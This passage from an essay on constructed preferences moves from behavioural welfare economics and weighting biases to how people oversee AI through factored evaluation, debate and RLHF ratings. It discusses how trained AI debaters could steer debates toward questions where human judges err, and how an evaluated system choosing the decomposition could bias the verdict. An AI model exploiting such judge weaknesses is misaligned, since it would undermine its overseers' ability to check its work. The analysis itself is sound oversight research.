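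The students' own explanations are just as mixed. When they revised an answer, they said 45.7 percent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4 percent of the time that answering all the questions "made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the theory's requirements, arguing that thinking had helped students understand their preferences. Taken literally, though, the second reply describes a new preference, not the discovery of an old one. If Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is right, most of the students who gave that reply were wrong about why they revised their answers.

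The students also did not move towards the answers they had given in any particular frame. Benjamin and colleagues had thought that people might revise towards their choices in the simpler frames, which would have made those frames a useful guide to what people want.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck ran a similar test with real money in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). According to Benjamin and colleagues, who describe a 2020 draft, participants could select rules that would choose between lotteries for them. They selected rules based on the standard requirements of rationality about 85 percent of the time, and rules that did the opposite about 10 percent of the time. When later shown that one of their choices broke a rule they had selected, they changed the choice 47 percent of the time, dropped the rule 13 percent of the time, did both 3 percent of the time, and left the conflict alone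 37 percent of the time.

When a choice conflicted with a rule, participants were more than three times as likely to give up the choice as the rule. This suggests they regarded many of their choices as mistakes. But a rule can sound attractive in the abstract when nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it, and the opposite of a sensible rule is not a serious alternative. Participants also left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, even though they had picked the rules themselves.

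Experimenters can avoid most of the pressure by letting people revise their choices without pointing out any conflict. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman did this with a set of 25 risky choices. On an index where 1 means full consistency with expected utility theory, the average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to 1. Participants could revise only some of their choices, so the increase probably understates how much they would have corrected.

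Studies of the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings are harder to interpret. Asking people to write down their reasons before choosing eliminated the framing effect in a 1991 experiment, but only reduced it in three experiments from 1997. When two other teams showed people both wordings together, the share who took the gamble was between the shares under each wording alone. One of these teams, which included Tversky, concluded that if a person's decision changes with the frame, the data are not enough to infer what the person really prefers.

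These experiments make it likely that people would want to correct many of their violations of simple rules. They are much weaker evidence that people already had the preferences they ended up with.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists who advise governments still need some measure of what is good for people. Preference purification is the attempt to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and to treat that as their true preference. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on something like it when they recommend nudges, which are changes in how options appear that are meant to make people better off by their own standards. In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager must decide which foods to put at the front of the counter, knowing that customers tend to take whatever is most prominent.

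Infante and colleagues point out a tension in this example. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the manager can't give customers what they want, because customers whose choices depend on the display have no well-formed preferences. But Sunstein and Thaler also want the manager to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment, which seems to require preferences of some kind.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification implicitly models a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. Psychologists describe the shell in detail, but they have no theory of the inner agent or of how it would come to have consistent preferences.

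Better reasoning might not produce consistent preferences. Sunstein and Thaler define bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A customer with all these advantages could still want cake when the cake is in front of them and fruit when it isn't. Neither choice has to involve a false belief or faulty logic, so correcting errors would not remove the inconsistency.

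The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", replied in 2016 that purification doesn't require an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets them as soon as they are over. It seems uncontroversial that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. We can infer this from her other attitudes without supposing that a second, rational woman lives inside her. Infante and colleagues answered that the example makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent, and the two sides made little further progress.

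A different definition of purified preferences avoids the dispute about hidden mental processes. It defines them as the preferences a person would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with one another and they were otherwise as similar as possible to their real self. On this account, rationality depends on whether a person's attitudes are consistent, regardless of how the person arrived at them. The woman intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, so replacing her intention to eat cake makes her consistent.

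Dropping her intention to stay healthy would also make her consistent with a single change. Defenders of this definition can break the tie with common knowledge about welfare, such as that being healthy is usually good for people. They then have to treat preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of. This seems reasonable for the woman with the cake, but it doesn't help with the mug. Someone who would sell at $7.12 and choose at $3.12 can become consistent by changing either figure, and there is no common knowledge about how much a person should like a mug.

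### Incompatible requirements

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists should state openly which values they rely on when they make such corrections. Their argument uses two requirements that both look reasonable. Consumer sovereignty says that what a person chooses in a given context is what is best for them in that context. Normative context-independence says that what is best for a person does not depend on irrelevant features of the context. If *C* stands for the person's choices, ≻ for the ranking that matters for their welfare, and *f* and *g* for two contexts, the requirements are

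$$\succ_f \;=\; C_f \ \text{ and } \ \succ_g \;=\; C_g, \qquad\qquad \succ_f \;=\; \succ_g$$

Consumer sovereignty and context-independence together imply that the person chooses the same way in both contexts. Traditional economists assumed that people do, so they never had to decide between the two requirements. When choices differ, economists have to give up at least one. Under consumer sovereignty, the mug would be worth $7.12 to a seller and $3.12 to a chooser, and neither would be mistaken. Context-independence requires the mug to have a single value but doesn't determine what that value is.

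A weaker requirement, which they call normative individualism, would keep welfare tied to what people choose. Under it, an option is better if the person chooses it in every context, and it can't be better if they never choose it. The mug's value could then be anywhere between the two figures.

Their earlier paper, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics: an impossibility result*, pointed out that purification needs context-independence, which is hard to justify when people's behaviour does depend on context. It concluded only that a general method of finding true preferences "might be impossible". The two requirements do logically conflict, but it doesn't follow that purification is impossible. Someone with independent evidence about which context misleads people could still use it to infer what they prefer, as with the electricity tariffs.

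Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that people's wishes are often too vague to determine a complete ranking. Rationality may require them to settle on one, but that doesn't mean there is a particular ranking they ought to settle on. This objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the correct theory of rationality.

One of Thoma's examples concerns three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
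|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who compares flats two at a time and picks the one with more advantages will prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. These circular preferences are irrational, and an estate agent could exploit them by charging for each swap. Reversing any one of the three would remove the circularity. But if the person has never decided how much a short commute matters compared with a large flat, no fact about the person determines which preference to reverse.

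The same can happen with risk. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, with prizes that Thoma has adjusted for inflation, people can have €250 million for certain or take a gamble with an 89 percent chance of €250 million, a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of €250 million and a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion, and many take the larger prize. If *u* is the value of a prize in millions of euros and nothing is worth zero, these choices imply

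$$u(250) > 0.89\,u(250) + 0.10\,u(1250) \;\Rightarrow\; 0.11\,u(250) > 0.10\,u(1250)$$

$$0.10\,u(1250) > 0.11\,u(250)$$

The two conclusions contradict each other. A person can become consistent by being more cautious in the second choice or bolder in the first, and expected utility theory permits both. Asking people for their reasons may not settle the matter. When Slovic and Tversky presented arguments for and against the theory in 1974, participants found the argument against it more convincing, although most of them had chosen in line with the theory.

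Thoma's argument gives another way to understand the Cornell students who said the questions had changed what they wanted. They may have been right to make their choices consistent even if they had no hidden preference to recover. Before they decided, there may have been no answer to which of their conflicting choices was better for them.

This doesn't apply to people who have definite wishes and merely misreport them. It also doesn't affect every method. Bernheim and Rangel's approach can accept that some options have no definite ranking, because it leaves two options unranked when the choice between them changes with the frame. But when someone's wishes really are vague, an economist who insists on a single figure has to base it on something other than those wishes, such as a general view of what is good for people. The figure may still be useful, but it doesn't measure what that person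 wants.

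## 2018 to 2026: Whether a judgment made in parts has one correct result

An economist can decline to put a figure on a person's vague wishes, but people who oversee AI systems often have to accept or reject what a system has produced. An AI system can write a program or a research report that would take one person weeks to check, and checking it may require knowledge that no single judge has.

Factored evaluation deals with this by showing each judge only a small part of the work and then combining the judgments. In debate, another method, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who has to settle only the points they dispute. Suppose checking a report means dividing each question into ten smaller ones, four times over. Factored evaluation would need judgments on 10,000 small questions. A debate could follow the one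 disputed question at each level and bring a single small question to the judge.

Both methods assume that the small judgments add up to what a careful person would conclude about the whole. If different ways of dividing the work give different results, overseers need to know whether one of those results is right.

### Arguments about film reviews

Ought, a research organisation, tested factored evaluation on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that a film took a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it with supporting claims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

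Each participant saw one step and judged how likely it was to hold. Some read the quotations and judged a supporting claim, while others assumed the supporting claims were true and judged the main claim. An argument passed only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 of these argument trees and 2,722 judgments. For comparison, participants also judged the main claims both alone and with quotations but no supporting claims.

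| What participants saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only the claim could do no better than guess, so the arguments helped. But the difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the extra steps helped. Ought also chose the scoring rules for each row after seeing the results. These rules set which judgment of a step to use, such as the median or one of the lowest, and how high that judgment had to be for the step to pass. Under two other sets of rules, accuracy on the full arguments was 59 and 55 percent, compared with 51 percent for calling every claim false.

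Requiring every step to pass also makes the result depend on the number of steps. Suppose judges pass a sound step 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are unrelated. A sound argument will pass 59 percent of the time if it has 5 steps, but 12 percent of the time if it has 20. Someone could turn a likely acceptance into a likely rejection by splitting the same argument into more steps.

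Dividing the argument also removed context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support this claim. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, and no short quotation conveyed it. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread despite a ban in China. The supporting claims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure separately, and judges did not notice that the pleasure was about the film's artistic treatment of history instead.

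Ought could identify these failures because someone who had read the whole review had supplied the right answer. Even so, Ought looked into the errors and decided that in eight of the trees that judges got wrong, it had been unclear whether the main claim was true.

### What a list of claims leaves out

AI models can also do this kind of judging, either in parts or as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had them decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out some of the reference counted as only partly supported.

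Under one set of instructions, the model listed the candidate answer's claims and checked each against the reference answer. Under another, it listed the reference answer's claims and checked whether the candidate answer covered them. Under a third, it judged the candidate answer as a whole. The table shows how often three of the models were right on questions with several correct answers.

| Model | Listing the candidate's claims | Judging the whole | Listing the reference's claims |
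|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so a model that checks only those claims will find nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete answers this way. Listing the claims in both the candidate answer and the reference was less accurate than listing only the reference's claims, and it cost more. On a different set of questions, where the wrong answers were popular misconceptions that contradicted the reference, listing the candidate's claims worked at least as well as judging the answer as a whole.

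These models are no longer the strongest available, so the exact figures may be out of date. The scores also depend on what counts as correct. Zhang had made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's answers, and listing the reference's claims tests for that almost directly. Zhang then labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a looser standard of completeness. By that standard, listing the candidate's claims beat judging the whole for every model, reversing the earlier result. One person's labels for 60 answers are weak evidence about which method is better in general. But the reversal shows that we can't call one decomposition more accurate than another until we have chosen a standard, and people may disagree about the standard when the question is about values.

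### Splitting an attribute gives it more weight

Decision analysts had been dividing value questions into parts for decades before anyone tried it with AI. They list the attributes that matter, score each option on each attribute, and ask people how much weight each attribute should have. The value of an option *x* is then

$$v(x) = w_1 v_1(x) + w_2 v_2(x) + \dots + w_n v_n(x), \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

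If an analyst splits "environment" into "water quality" and "wildlife", and these cover everything the original attribute did, their weights should add up to its weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that they usually add up to more. The experimenters divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes, and participants gave more weight to the objectives described in more detail. Several weighting methods produced this effect, although those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options were somewhat less prone to it. Weber and colleagues thought that detail made an objective more noticeable and easier to recall, which resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers.

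Telling people about the effect doesn't reliably prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tried to reduce the effect with instructions and training. Most of the university students avoided it. But nearly all of the local residents showed it, even though they presumably knew and cared more about the lake than the students did. The total weight the residents gave an objective grew in proportion to the number of parts it was split into.

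The order of the questions also matters. Someone weighting one benefit and four kinds of harm gives harm 80 percent of the weight if they divide it equally among all five items, but 50 percent if they first divide it equally between benefit and harm and then divide harm's share among the four kinds. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected 61 real decisions about energy and the environment, most of which used the second procedure. In 71 percent of the 103 sets of weights that allowed a comparison, the items in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third, the two groups' total weights were nearly equal, regardless of how many items each contained. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody asked the same people to weight a differently organised list.

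An average over many people can also mislead. Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) showed that a group's average weights could change when an attribute was split, even though a member of the group was perfectly consistent. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that individuals' weights did change, but that splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. Correcting everyone's answers by the same amount would therefore be wrong.

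Their explanation was that people mostly use the numbers to express the order of importance. One weighting method asks people to give 10 points to the least important attribute and work upwards, and another asks them to give 100 to the most important and work down. In Pöyhönen's example, someone answers 10, 20, 40 and 70 by the first method and 70, 80, 90 and 100 by the second. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets 50 percent of the weight by the first method and 29 percent by the second. Splitting an attribute has a similar effect. A person who gives benefit 100 points and harm 90 puts 47 percent of the weight on harm. If the same person gives benefit 100 and two kinds of harm 90 and 80, the two harms together get 63 percent. Such a person may have a stable ranking of what matters but no stable weights.

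### Judging options together or one at a time

Dividing up the work also determines what each judge can compare. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, review experiments in which the ranking of options reversed when people saw them one at a time instead of side by side. In one, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour about the income from a vacant lot. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75 percent found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent gave the equal split the higher rating.

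According to Hsee and colleagues, some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison and so have little influence when people see one option at a time. If two applicants scored 610 and 590 on an admissions test, a reader who sees only one of them and knows nothing about the test can't tell whether the score is good. To a reader who knows that the average is 600, the score of 610 seems good and 590 seems bad, but if the average is 500, both seem good.

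This also explains the experiment on programmers' salaries. People who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 if that candidate had better grades and $26,800 if that candidate had more experience. People who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. Seeing both raised the experienced candidate's salary by $6,400 and lowered the other's by only $1,500.

Side-by-side judgments look better in the salary example because the comparison shows how much experience counts as a lot. They aren't obviously better in the dispute. Seeing both settlements draws attention to the extra $100, but the person will live with only one settlement and may then mind the inequality more than they expected. Landy and colleagues also found such reversals in moral judgments, where it is just as hard to say which way of asking is right.

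A judge in factored evaluation usually sees one small item and has little to compare it with, while a judge in a debate sees two answers side by side. The two methods could therefore rank the same pair of answers differently, even if no judge misunderstood anything.

### Permit or forbid

An invented case shows how splitting one item into two can change a verdict. A hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system send patients their test results before a doctor has read them. Judges score the benefit of faster results at +8 and the harm at −7. One form lists only "benefit" and "harm", and the judges weight them equally, which gives a weighted total of +0.5. The other form splits harm into distress to patients and mistakes that no doctor catches. The judges score each at −7 and give each 30 percent of the weight, so harm now has 60 percent and the total falls to −1.

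| Items on the form | Calculation | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, harm | 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 7 | +0.5 | Permit |
| Benefit, two kinds of harm | 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 7 | −1.0 | Forbid |

The verdict changes once harm has more than 8/15 (about 53 percent) of the weight, so even a small splitting effect would be enough. If the harm had scored −4, the hospital would have permitted the plan under both forms, with totals of +2.0 and +0.8. As with moral dilemmas, the frame matters most when the considerations on each side are nearly balanced.

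According to the stable-value explanation, the judges have a true weight for harm and at least one form distorts it. If the true weight is 50 percent, the longer form exaggerates harm and the hospital should permit the plan. If it is 60 percent, the shorter form understates harm and the hospital should forbid it. As with the two values for the coffee mug, we can't tell from the verdicts alone which weight is true.

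Some possible causes of the difference are easy to check. The longer form may have reminded the judges of a harm they had forgotten, which would be a reason to trust it more. Or the judges may have counted the same harm under both kinds, because a missed mistake can also distress a patient. Anyone would want to correct these errors, whichever explanation of framing they accept.

The two explanations differ over what remains after such corrections. On the construction explanation, the judges had no exact weight for harm before they saw a form, and each form led them to produce one. Both verdicts follow from their weights, and neither set of weights is a misreport. There is then no decomposition-independent verdict, one that would be the same under every reasonable way of dividing the question. The hospital still has to decide, but it can't do so by finding out which form measured the judges'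 values correctly.

The judges could also have a stable but rough view, for instance that harm deserves between 45 and 65 percent of the weight. This would rule out extreme results but not settle the hospital's question.

### A judge who is sometimes wrong

In May 2025, Irving, writing for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed a way to protect debate from systematic errors by human judges. He modelled the judge as a source of random answers:

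$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

For each question in *X*, the judge *H* gives each possible answer in *Y* with some probability. The procedure is to ask the judge many small questions and combine the answers. Carrying it out in full would take too long, so two AI debaters argue about what the result would be.

Repeating a question averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so where the judge tends to be wrong, the procedure has to reach its result through other questions. Irving assumed that the judge makes mistakes of this kind on only a small share *ε* of questions, though nobody knows which ones:

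$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here *μ* describes how often each question comes up. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. The proposed protection lets Bob choose up to a fraction *ε* of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters are ideal reasoners, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors wherever they occurred.

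Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1 percent, so that Bob can change ten answers. If Alice has a single chain of reasoning, Bob can break it by changing one answer. If she has eleven arguments that share no questions, and any one of them would be enough to support her claim, he can't break them all. In effect, Alice has to show that her claim doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

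The protection depends on which questions count towards the 1 percent. Trained debaters may steer a debate towards strange questions that people rarely ask. All the questions in one debate could then come from the same 1 percent of everyday questions, and the judge could be wrong about every one. Overseers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

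Bob's set would also be too large to write down. Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking the copy whether to reject each question as it arises. Overseers could test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, and Irving had no complete solution to this.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could find *ε* by experiment, since many of the questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. In a pessimistic analogy from the same discussion, the judge is a machine that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Because questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, Bob could rewrite every answer that might help Alice.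 She would then lose even if she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the judge, so a protection this strict could reject many true claims.

The reply to Dai's question contained two suggestions. Overseers could sometimes spend more to get better answers, for example from a team with more expertise and time, and compare the ordinary answers with those. Or they could raise *ε* until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second suggestion, which "isn't amazing" according to the reply, sets *ε* by how much caution still allows useful work, and doesn't measure how often judges are wrong.

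The first suggestion would work well for Ought's film reviews, because someone with enough time could read the whole review. It would only partly help the hospital. An expert team could find forgotten harms and remove overlaps, but it would still have to organise the remaining harms, and its weights might depend on how it did so. Extra time and expertise did not shrink framing effects among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. If one careful team says "permit" and another says "forbid", the overseers must decide which team's procedure to trust before they can use either answer as the standard.

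An error is a departure from a correct answer. If the construction explanation is right about a question, no answer to it is correct in advance, so the judge's error rate on such questions has no definite value. Researchers who study how people weigh attributes have already had to adapt to this. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) point out in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* that researchers measure bias in factual estimates as distance from the true value, but when they study values they look for inconsistency between a person's answers.

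Overseers can measure inconsistency too. Suppose that two decompositions give different verdicts on a share *d* of yes-or-no questions. If each question has a correct answer, one of the two verdicts must be wrong whenever they differ, so the error rates of the two decompositions satisfy

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge d$$

If the verdicts from two decompositions differ on 10 percent of questions, at least one decomposition must be wrong on 5 percent or more. Such disagreement can show that an assumed error rate is too low for at least one of them, but it can never show that the rate is high enough, because both may give the same wrong verdict. If some questions have no correct answer, the disagreement rate *d* still measures how often the verdict depends on the split, but not how often it is wrong.

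### Correcting the shift

If judges do have stable weights, overseers could try to estimate how the split distorts them and undo the distortion. Jacobi and Hobbs developed a method for this in 2007, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They assumed that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them and then move towards their real preferences, but not far enough. In a simple version of this model, the weight *w* that someone gives to harm is

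$$w = (1-k)\,t + k\,a$$

where *t* is the true weight, *a* is harm's share under an equal division, and *k* is how strongly the person sticks to that starting point. On the hospital's shorter form *a* is 1/2, and on the longer form it is 2/3. The judges' weights of 50 and 60 percent imply that *k* is 0.6 and *t* is 50 percent, so the hospital should permit the plan.

But the answer depends on the assumed starting point. If the judges had started with 40 percent for harm on the shorter form and about 57 percent on the longer one, perhaps because both forms mentioned the benefit first, the same weights would imply a true weight of 65 percent, and the hospital should forbid the plan. The formula also produces a value of *t* whether or not the judges had any weight in mind before they saw the form.

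Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes in two ways. The differences were consistent with people starting from equal weights. The real cases that Marttunen and colleagues collected showed no general tendency towards equal weights, with the highest weight for a main objective averaging .43 and the lowest .15. This is compatible with the model, since people could start from equal weights and still move a long way, but it doesn't independently support that starting point.

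Sun and colleagues tested a correction that needs no estimate of the starting point. In their experiment, 336 people made trade-offs between the attributes of apartments. The weights depended on whether people compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one, and using both comparisons reduced the bias. In practice, this makes answers less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it finds a true weight only if one exists and the two distortions roughly cancel out.

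### Accepting only what the splits agree on

Overseers could instead accept a verdict only if different decompositions all lead to it, much as some economists accept a preference only if it holds in every frame. They could do this without knowing the true weight, or whether there is one. They would permit the hospital's plan if the harm scored −4, because both forms gave a positive total, but would reach no verdict if it scored −7.

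The rule works only if there is a limit on which decompositions count. If judges divide the weight equally among the items they see, nine kinds of harm that score −1 each will outweigh one benefit of +8. Anyone who wanted to block a plan could keep dividing its harms until one version came out negative. A reasonable limit might require that the items don't overlap, leave out nothing important, and describe benefits and harms in similar detail. Hämäläinen and Alaja likewise recommend balancing the structure of the problem. But people can disagree about what counts as similar detail, and that disagreement could decide a close case.

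The overseers also need to know what to do when different decompositions give different verdicts. If the hospital forbids every plan in such cases, it has in effect decided that avoiding harm matters more than gaining benefits whenever the two are close. If it sends these cases to a committee, the committee will need its own way of dividing up the question.

Irving's protection partly resembles this rule, since it accepts only claims that survive some changes to the judge's answers. Overseers could adapt it to value questions by letting Bob replace any answer that changes under another reasonable split. They could find those answers by asking the question in different ways, without needing to know which answers were correct. Alice would then win only if her argument didn't depend on answers Bob could replace. This could be a serious drawback, because the answers may change on many of the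 questions that matter most.

### Choosing a procedure and defending it

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compared measuring preferences to architecture, as Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had done before. It proposed a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding known faults in the process. The code would vary with the purpose of the measurement. For example, a company that wants to predict what shoppers will buy may need to reproduce the hurried conditions of a shop, while a government designing a policy may want to give people time and help.

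*Beyond choice architecture* (Árvai and Gregory, 2021) describes such a procedure for decisions about climate change. Participants define the problem, say what matters to them, develop options, estimate the consequences, face the trade-offs, and then carry out the decision and monitor the results. The paper cites research in which people failed to think of many objectives that they later recognised as important. This is a strong argument for dividing a decision into parts, and it holds whether the procedure uncovers values or builds them.

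They judge a decision by whether the chosen option fits the priorities people have set. The splitting experiments show a weakness in this standard, because those priorities may depend on how the list divides the objectives. Árvai and Gregory report that participants in their projects were satisfied with the results and thought them technically sound. But people who followed a different procedure and reached a different result might have been equally satisfied.

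A good procedure can at least remove some known faults. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tested a three-step process for avoiding the prominence effect, the extra weight people give to the most important attribute when they choose. Participants first practised the method with values the analysts supplied, then used it on a familiar decision, and finally on the real one. The resulting weights seemed free of the effect, but the test involved only two people, both managers of oyster habitats.

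Pöyhönen suggested including a test for the effects of splitting in the procedure. An analyst would divide an attribute, show the person how the weights had changed, and ask them to resolve any conflict. Early trials with small groups suggested that people who understood the method better showed less bias. Pöyhönen expected this process to produce unbiased weights. But the Cornell students who reconsidered their investment choices became much more consistent within each session than between sessions. The hospital's judges might likewise settle on 50 percent one week and 60 percent the next.

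Two procedures could give opposite verdicts on the hospital's plan even if neither left out a harm or counted anything twice. The hospital would have to defend its choice of procedure on grounds other than accuracy, for instance that its form lists the harms patients mention. It should choose before it sees the verdicts, so that nobody can pick the procedure that gives the answer they want. For the same reason, it should not let the AI system under review decide how to divide the question.

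## 2024 to 2026: How stable the human ratings used to train AI are

The hospital's judges could take their time over one plan. Developers train AI systems on far more human judgments, and they usually collect each one only once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of a language model's responses or give a single response a score. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, each response has a fixed reward *r*, and the odds that someone chooses A over B depend only on the difference between the rewards:

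$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

If someone chooses A three times out of four, the formula sets A's reward about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher than the other option's and treats the fourth answer as random error. It has no separate term for the effect of framing, so if the page layout makes people favour A, the reward model will learn that effect as part of A's value.

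### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependants and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions, which were about two days apart.

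On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Two answers from the same person to the same case conflict more often than that. If someone gives their less common answer 20 percent of the time, their answers on two separate occasions will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

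Some of the same researchers had already found this pattern in smaller groups. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time in three cases where people disagreed. When people departed from their usual answer, they took longer, in one case averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1, so haste probably wasn't the main cause of the inconsistency.

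Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to other cases to estimate how close each repeated case was for that person. People changed their answers more often in close cases, which Keswani and colleagues took as a sign that the changes weren't just random noise. But the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same pattern. A person should choose the patient with the higher score 95 percent of the time if the gap is 3, but only 62 percent of the time if it is 0.5. Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference would have a similar effect, since someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick either without changing their mind.

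Drift in people's decision rules would be harder to explain as random error. Both teams fitted a statistical rule to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the rules from different sessions would choose the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues found about 80 percent agreement between one person's sessions, compared with 88 percent for a simulated chooser who followed a single rule without error. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from estimating each rule from only 60 answers. A real person who kept the same rule but made some random errors would also score below 88 percent.

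The larger study gives better evidence of drift. Rules fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), and random error alone would not grow with time. The drift mattered most for 153 people whose answers and fitted rules were both less stable than average. Models trained on one of their sessions became worse at predicting their later choices in three of four tests. Some people's way of deciding probably changed, though the average drift was small.

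Even the people with the most stable answers and rules changed somewhat, mostly by relying more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis suggests, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to follow a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by tiredness, and they acknowledge that one can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

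Both teams shuffled the features and the patients' positions each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated cases. Their instability figures therefore include any layout effect as well as random error.

### When a rating may not be a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. The paper sorts ratings into four categories, including Converse's non-attitudes.

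| Category | What the rating reflects | What developers should do | Share of 44 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen the raters | 9% |
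| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | Train on it | 2% |

The percentages come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI replies in conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

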